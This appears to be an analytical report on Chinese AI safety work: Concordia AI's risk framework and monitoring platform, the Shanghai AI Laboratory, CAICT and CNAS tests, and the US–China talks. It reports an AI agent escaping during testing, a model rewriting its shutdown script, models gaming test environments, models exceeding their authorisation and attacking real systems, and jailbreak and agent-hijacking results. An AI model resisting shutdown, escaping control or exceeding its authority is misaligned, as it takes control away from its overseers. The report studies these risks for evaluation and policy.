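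Concordia AI attributes that understanding to the Geneva talks, which seems to give them too much credit. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the talks produced no meaningful progress, and a participant in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* recalls a long push by the Biden administration to get AI onto the leaders' own agenda. Concordia AI was also more hopeful about the May summit than some outside specialists. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit almost unfruitful on science and technology.

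In September Xi spent three days in Washington. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but reported no major breakthrough. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to China's summary, as reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Before the visit, Concordia AI had treated the new TC260 framework as a clue to China's position. It devoted its newsletter of 15 October to what should come next.

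A channel for incidents would be useful in cases like one that Tsinghua CISS describes. It cites reports that an OpenAI agent escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu helped contain it.

### Attendance, wording and policy

Concordia AI has spoken to ministers, appeared alongside senior Chinese scientists and brought UN officials to its own events. It is harder to establish whether anyone has acted differently as a result.

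Besides the addition of chemistry, there is some evidence that the International AI Safety Report has given Chinese analysts terms they now use. Before the May summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading security think tank, cited the report to argue that managing AI risk had become a global task. Tsinghua CISS used the report's three categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) to suggest an agenda for the official dialogue. Ng, who helped write the report, deserves a share of the credit with its other writers. The evidence is weaker for "red lines", because Premier Li Qiang used the phrase at Davos four months before Tse's speech in Seoul.

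The available evidence does not show that these talks changed policy. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles the subject of Concordia AI's workshop fourteen months earlier, but that does not show that the workshop led to it. There are also simpler explanations. According to the account in ChinaTalk, Chinese leaders first agreed to discuss AI because they saw little to lose and the world expected the two powers to lead. By 2026 they also had to consider Mythos, an Anthropic model with a striking ability to hack, which the Chinese security think tank cited as an example of the danger.

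CnAISDA can be credited more plausibly to unofficial exchange as a whole than to Concordia AI alone. The Carnegie Endowment traces it to a small group of Chinese policy entrepreneurs whose ideas developed through both the international debate on frontier risks and domestic priorities. It names Yao, Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, all of whom signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. The institution they built has no power over companies.

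Critics think the talks do too little good and also cause harm. A Chinese official can gain a reputation for responsibility by opening a safety forum while companies fail to keep their promises, as with the Seoul commitments. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate on safety in good faith, and that Washington should pair a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls.

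At Concordia AI's 2024 forum, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommended "safety in parallel", in which experts compare methods and each country adopts the useful ones for its own reasons, so that no country has to trust another's promises. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the official dialogue work in much the same way, with technical experts beside senior officials and export controls excluded from the agenda. Graylin cites as a precedent the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded while expecting to remain adversaries.

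This answers McGuire when the talks cover a testing method or a warning about a dangerous flaw, which an American laboratory can use whatever China's motives are. It is a poor defence of joint declarations, which are valuable only if people keep to them. Even useful methods need someone with the power to apply them, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the people who know most about testing models often lack that power.

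## Testing models for severe risks: the 2025 framework and the monitoring platform

In July 2025 Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide to judging when a model has become too dangerous to release or to keep developing. It sorts risks by source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, loss of control from a model's own tendency to undermine human control, and accidents from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgements, for example in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks come from a poor fit between AI and the institutions around it, so they can arise even if no single model is dangerous.

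Developers analyse a risk by looking at the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. Suppose a developer is worried that a model will help someone make a pathogen. The environment might be a public chat service that does not check users' identities. The threat source would be a malicious user, and the enabling capability might be skill at troubleshooting failed laboratory procedures. The harm requires all three, so a company can reduce the risk by vetting its users, without changing the model's skill in biology, as long as it has not released the model's weights.

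The framework then sets two limits. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line marks an earlier warning, usually a concrete scenario in which a model could contribute to that outcome. A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. The framework is not binding on anyone, because it is the work of a laboratory and a private organisation.

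### What Shanghai AI Laboratory found

The laboratory applied the framework to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report it issued under its own name the same month. Concordia AI helped write the framework, but the laboratory ran the tests.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or for "uncontrolled AI R&D", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing different ones. Most stayed green for self-replication and strategic deception, though some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion because they were good at changing people's opinions. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were yellow, and it wanted more detailed study of the threats before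 going further.

The red-line result is less reassuring than it sounds because the list of models left out some of the strongest at the time. It included OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but not the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were already available. Three of the open models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody expected them to come near a red line.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), reports tests of 13 newer models. All 21 authors are at the laboratory, including its director, Zhou Bowen. To test cyber offence, they used "capture the flag" exercises, in which an AI agent must break into a server and find hidden text. The agents solved easy and medium-difficulty exercises but failed those that needed long planning, and they seldom recovered from a failed first attempt. More worryingly, the experiment on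 deception found that a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects when 1% to 5% of its training data was flawed.

Liu and colleagues also tried remedies. One training method reduced the shift in a model's opinions by up to 62% when another model tried to persuade it. Safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection against agents picking up unsafe habits from their own stored memories and tools.

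The update did not retest biology or chemistry, the areas where the 2025 report's conclusions were least certain. The update's summary also does not assign the 13 models to zones, so it is hard to tell from the summary whether the July 2025 findings still held.

### How the monitoring platform scores a model

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025 to repeat the same kinds of test on new models as they came out. The platform initially tested models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks in four areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

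In each area the testers run a model through published benchmarks and turn the results into two scores. The Capability Score reflects how good the model is at dangerous skills. In biology, for example, one benchmark tests whether it can find errors in laboratory protocols, and another whether it can interpret DNA and protein sequences. The Safety Score reflects how well the model's safeguards work or how honest it is. Some of these benchmarks measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. StrongReject uses 31 "jailbreaks", or ways of getting round a model's safeguards. MASK tests whether the model tells the truth.

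The platform then combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which goes up when a model becomes more capable and down when it becomes safer. A simple formula, which is not Concordia AI's own, shows how such an index behaves:

Risk = Capability × (100 − Safety) ÷ 100

A hypothetical model with a capability score of 50 and a safety score of 60 has a risk index of 50 × (100 − 60) ÷ 100, or 20. If its successor a year later has a capability score of 70 and the same safety score, the index rises by 40%, to 28, even though nobody has weakened the safeguards. To bring it back to 20, the developer would have to raise the safety score to a little over 71.

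The index can also rise by the same amount for different reasons. The first model's risk would go from 20 to 30 if either its capability rose from 50 to 75 or its safety fell from 60 to 40, with the other score unchanged. Readers therefore need both scores as well as the index to know what has happened to a model.

### Results from November 2025 to August 2026

The first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and compared it with a year earlier. The highest Risk Index any model had reached was up 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control.

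Capabilities had grown fastest in cyber offence. In a year, the best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7, and the best score on CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, rose from 25 to 40. In biology, four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. Safeguards had not kept up. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, while 35% refused less than 20%. Reasoning models were much more capable than others but about equally safe, so they made up most of the models that combined high capability with low safety. Only four models scored above 80 for honesty.

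OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices in all four areas throughout the year. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax in cyber offence, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell. The index rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan in biology and for xAI's Grok in loss of control.

*AI Safety in China #24* reports that Chinese and international newspapers covered the launch, including *People's Daily* and the *South China Morning Post*. Two of the leading American families had consistently low indices, while three Chinese families were coming down from a peak, so these results do not support the idea that Chinese models had risen close to American levels of risk. Grok's rise also makes it doubtful that there is a single American level. The index does not measure technical progress, since a less capable Chinese model can have a higher index than an American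 one if its safeguards are worse.

On 29 May 2026, Concordia AI published its first-quarter report. The headline finding was that safeguards against misuse had improved, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Version 2.0 of the platform followed at WAIC on 19 July, and Concordia AI announced its results on 12 August. It reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". Concordia AI did not identify the threshold or the models in the announcement's headline, and the threshold may not be a red line as defined in the 2025 framework.

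A severalfold rise is much larger than the first report's 17% to 50%. AI models became far more capable in 2026, and their cyber skills improved especially quickly. But the rise appeared along with a new version of the platform. If version 2.0 has harder tests or combines the scores differently, some of the increase comes from the change in measurement. Scoring the same older models under both versions would show how much. Without that comparison, the severalfold rise is weak evidence of how much more dangerous the models have become.

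### How far the scores can be trusted

Anyone can check the questions in a public benchmark, but the questions and answers can also end up in a model's training data. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is on a capability test, and safer than it is on a safety test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an American security company, keeps its questions private to avoid this, so outsiders have to trust the company's choice of questions.

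Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Once the best model scores 91.7 out of 100 on exploiting software flaws, the test can barely measure further progress, however large. A platform that tracks models over several years has to replace such tests, and each replacement makes new results harder to compare with old ones.

Concordia AI answered these criticisms most fully in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, a study of a single model published on 26 November 2026. The study adds harmful manipulation to the platform's four areas and compares the model with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The testers looked for signs that benchmark questions had leaked into training. They also read the test logs to see whether the model had refused to show what it could do, found an unintended route to the answer, or noticed that it was being tested.

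The model tended to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, although few exact shortcuts were available. It often recognised that two well-known tests of loss of control were tests. In the one about shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails (extra protections that a provider can put around a model) and in 12% with them.

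The 40% is hard to interpret, and Concordia AI rightly advises caution. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, or it might treat the test as a puzzle in which rewriting the script is a clever move. Still, this is a more direct test of loss of control than a questionnaire on honesty. The platform's first report called honesty an important proxy and an early warning sign, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but a model can answer truthfully and still take an action that nobody authorised.

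Refusals have a different weakness as a measure of safety, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. This matters for biology and chemistry, where a student and a poisoner may ask similar questions, and a developer could raise its model's Safety Score by making it refuse both.

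Open weights are a more serious problem for the platform. DeepSeek's model did much better with guardrails than without, and with them it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. But people who download a model can run it without the guardrails. When the testers attacked the model with jailbreaks they adapted as they went, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

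Concordia AI accepts the point and concludes that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities is not necessarily less risky once it is in use. Its tests do not quite cover the worst case, because the team used the model through an online interface and did not retrain the weights to remove the refusals, which a determined attacker could do.

Which model an index rates as more dangerous can depend on how much credit it gives to safeguards that people can remove. Under the simple formula above, a strong and well-protected model that scores 80 for both capability and safety has a risk of 16, while a weaker model with a capability of 40 and a safety of 50 has a higher risk of 20. If safeguards get only half as much credit, the order reverses, with the strong model's risk at 48 and the weaker one's at 30. The case for giving safeguards less credit is strong for open-weight models, and a reader who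 suspects that a ranking depends on this choice can go back to the separate capability and safety scores.

DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, which makes it a specific case of the general worry about consulting fees and conflicts of interest. According to Concordia AI, the two sides agreed the payment in advance, regardless of the outcome, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Those are good terms, and the published findings include unflattering failures, such as the rewritten shutdown scripts. The overall result was more favorable, with the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas.

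The assessment also adds to the very small number of published safety results that SemiAnalysis counted for specific Chinese models. But if the "0813" in the model's name is its release date, the results came out more than three months after people started using it.

### CAICT's tests and the CNAS assessment

CAICT had tested Chinese models for cyber misuse before the platform existed. In July 2025 it released results for 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high. CAICT published the full details that November. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, people without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques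 to get round their defences.

These figures are in some ways more informative than a Risk Index, because readers can easily understand what it means for a beginner to get working attack code one time in three. But CAICT anonymises most of its results, as ChinAI points out, so a customer often can't use them to avoid the worst model. Concordia AI names the models it scores and tests Chinese and foreign ones on the same benchmarks.

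CAICT observed that Chinese tests mostly check whether models comply with the country's laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks. Its November 2025 report did not discuss biological or chemical weapons, which *AI Safety in China #24* called surprising because CAICT's president had stressed the importance of these risks. This omission and the gap in Shanghai AI Laboratory's update make the platform's regular biology and chemistry scores a valuable part of Concordia AI's work.

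CAICT's later work deals more directly with loss of control. Hu Naying, a deputy head of safety governance at its AI institute, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that CAICT had tried to reproduce incidents reported by companies and research institutes elsewhere. Under certain test conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. Hu did not name the models and cautioned that such incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control. Some of the tests that led to incidents also ran with the usual protections switched off.

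Hu's criticism of current methods also applies to the platform. An agent's bad behaviour can be hidden among many normal operations, so its final answer may show no sign of it. A single test before release becomes outdated when the developer updates the model, connects it to new tools or gives it wider permissions. Regular scoring helps with new versions of a model, but question-and-answer benchmarks can't show what the same model does with access to a company's payment system.

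The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats Chinese models as a threat to the United States. Its *Red Lines* (June 2026) covers seven developers and argues for judging a system's risk by what it can do, not by how far it trails its American rivals. This is sound advice, because a model that can help make a weapon is dangerous even if a better one exists. The 2025 framework's red lines rest on the same idea.

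CNAS's most striking figure rests on narrower evidence than its headline use suggests. CNAS says that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The figure comes from a US government evaluation dated September 2025, so it describes models that DeepSeek had since replaced. It also concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and is little evidence of whether a model would help a user who wanted to do harm. CNAS also reported that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, against a human average of 22.6%, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation with a critical introduction. This is consistent with Concordia AI's 2025 finding that several models did better than human experts on other biology tests.

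Much of the CNAS assessment concerns dangers that Concordia AI's platform does not measure. CNAS counts censorship, espionage and foreign dependence on cheap Chinese software as risks, and holds that the most significant dangers come from the political system behind the models. A low Risk Index should therefore not reassure anyone worried about these dangers. The two organizations are closer on weapons and cyberattacks than their politics would suggest. CNAS complains that the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them late, and wants one within 72 hours of each release. Concordia AI can't match that speed, but it had been publishing scores for Chinese models for more than six months when the CNAS assessment appeared, and CNAS could compare those scores with American models' scores on the same tests.
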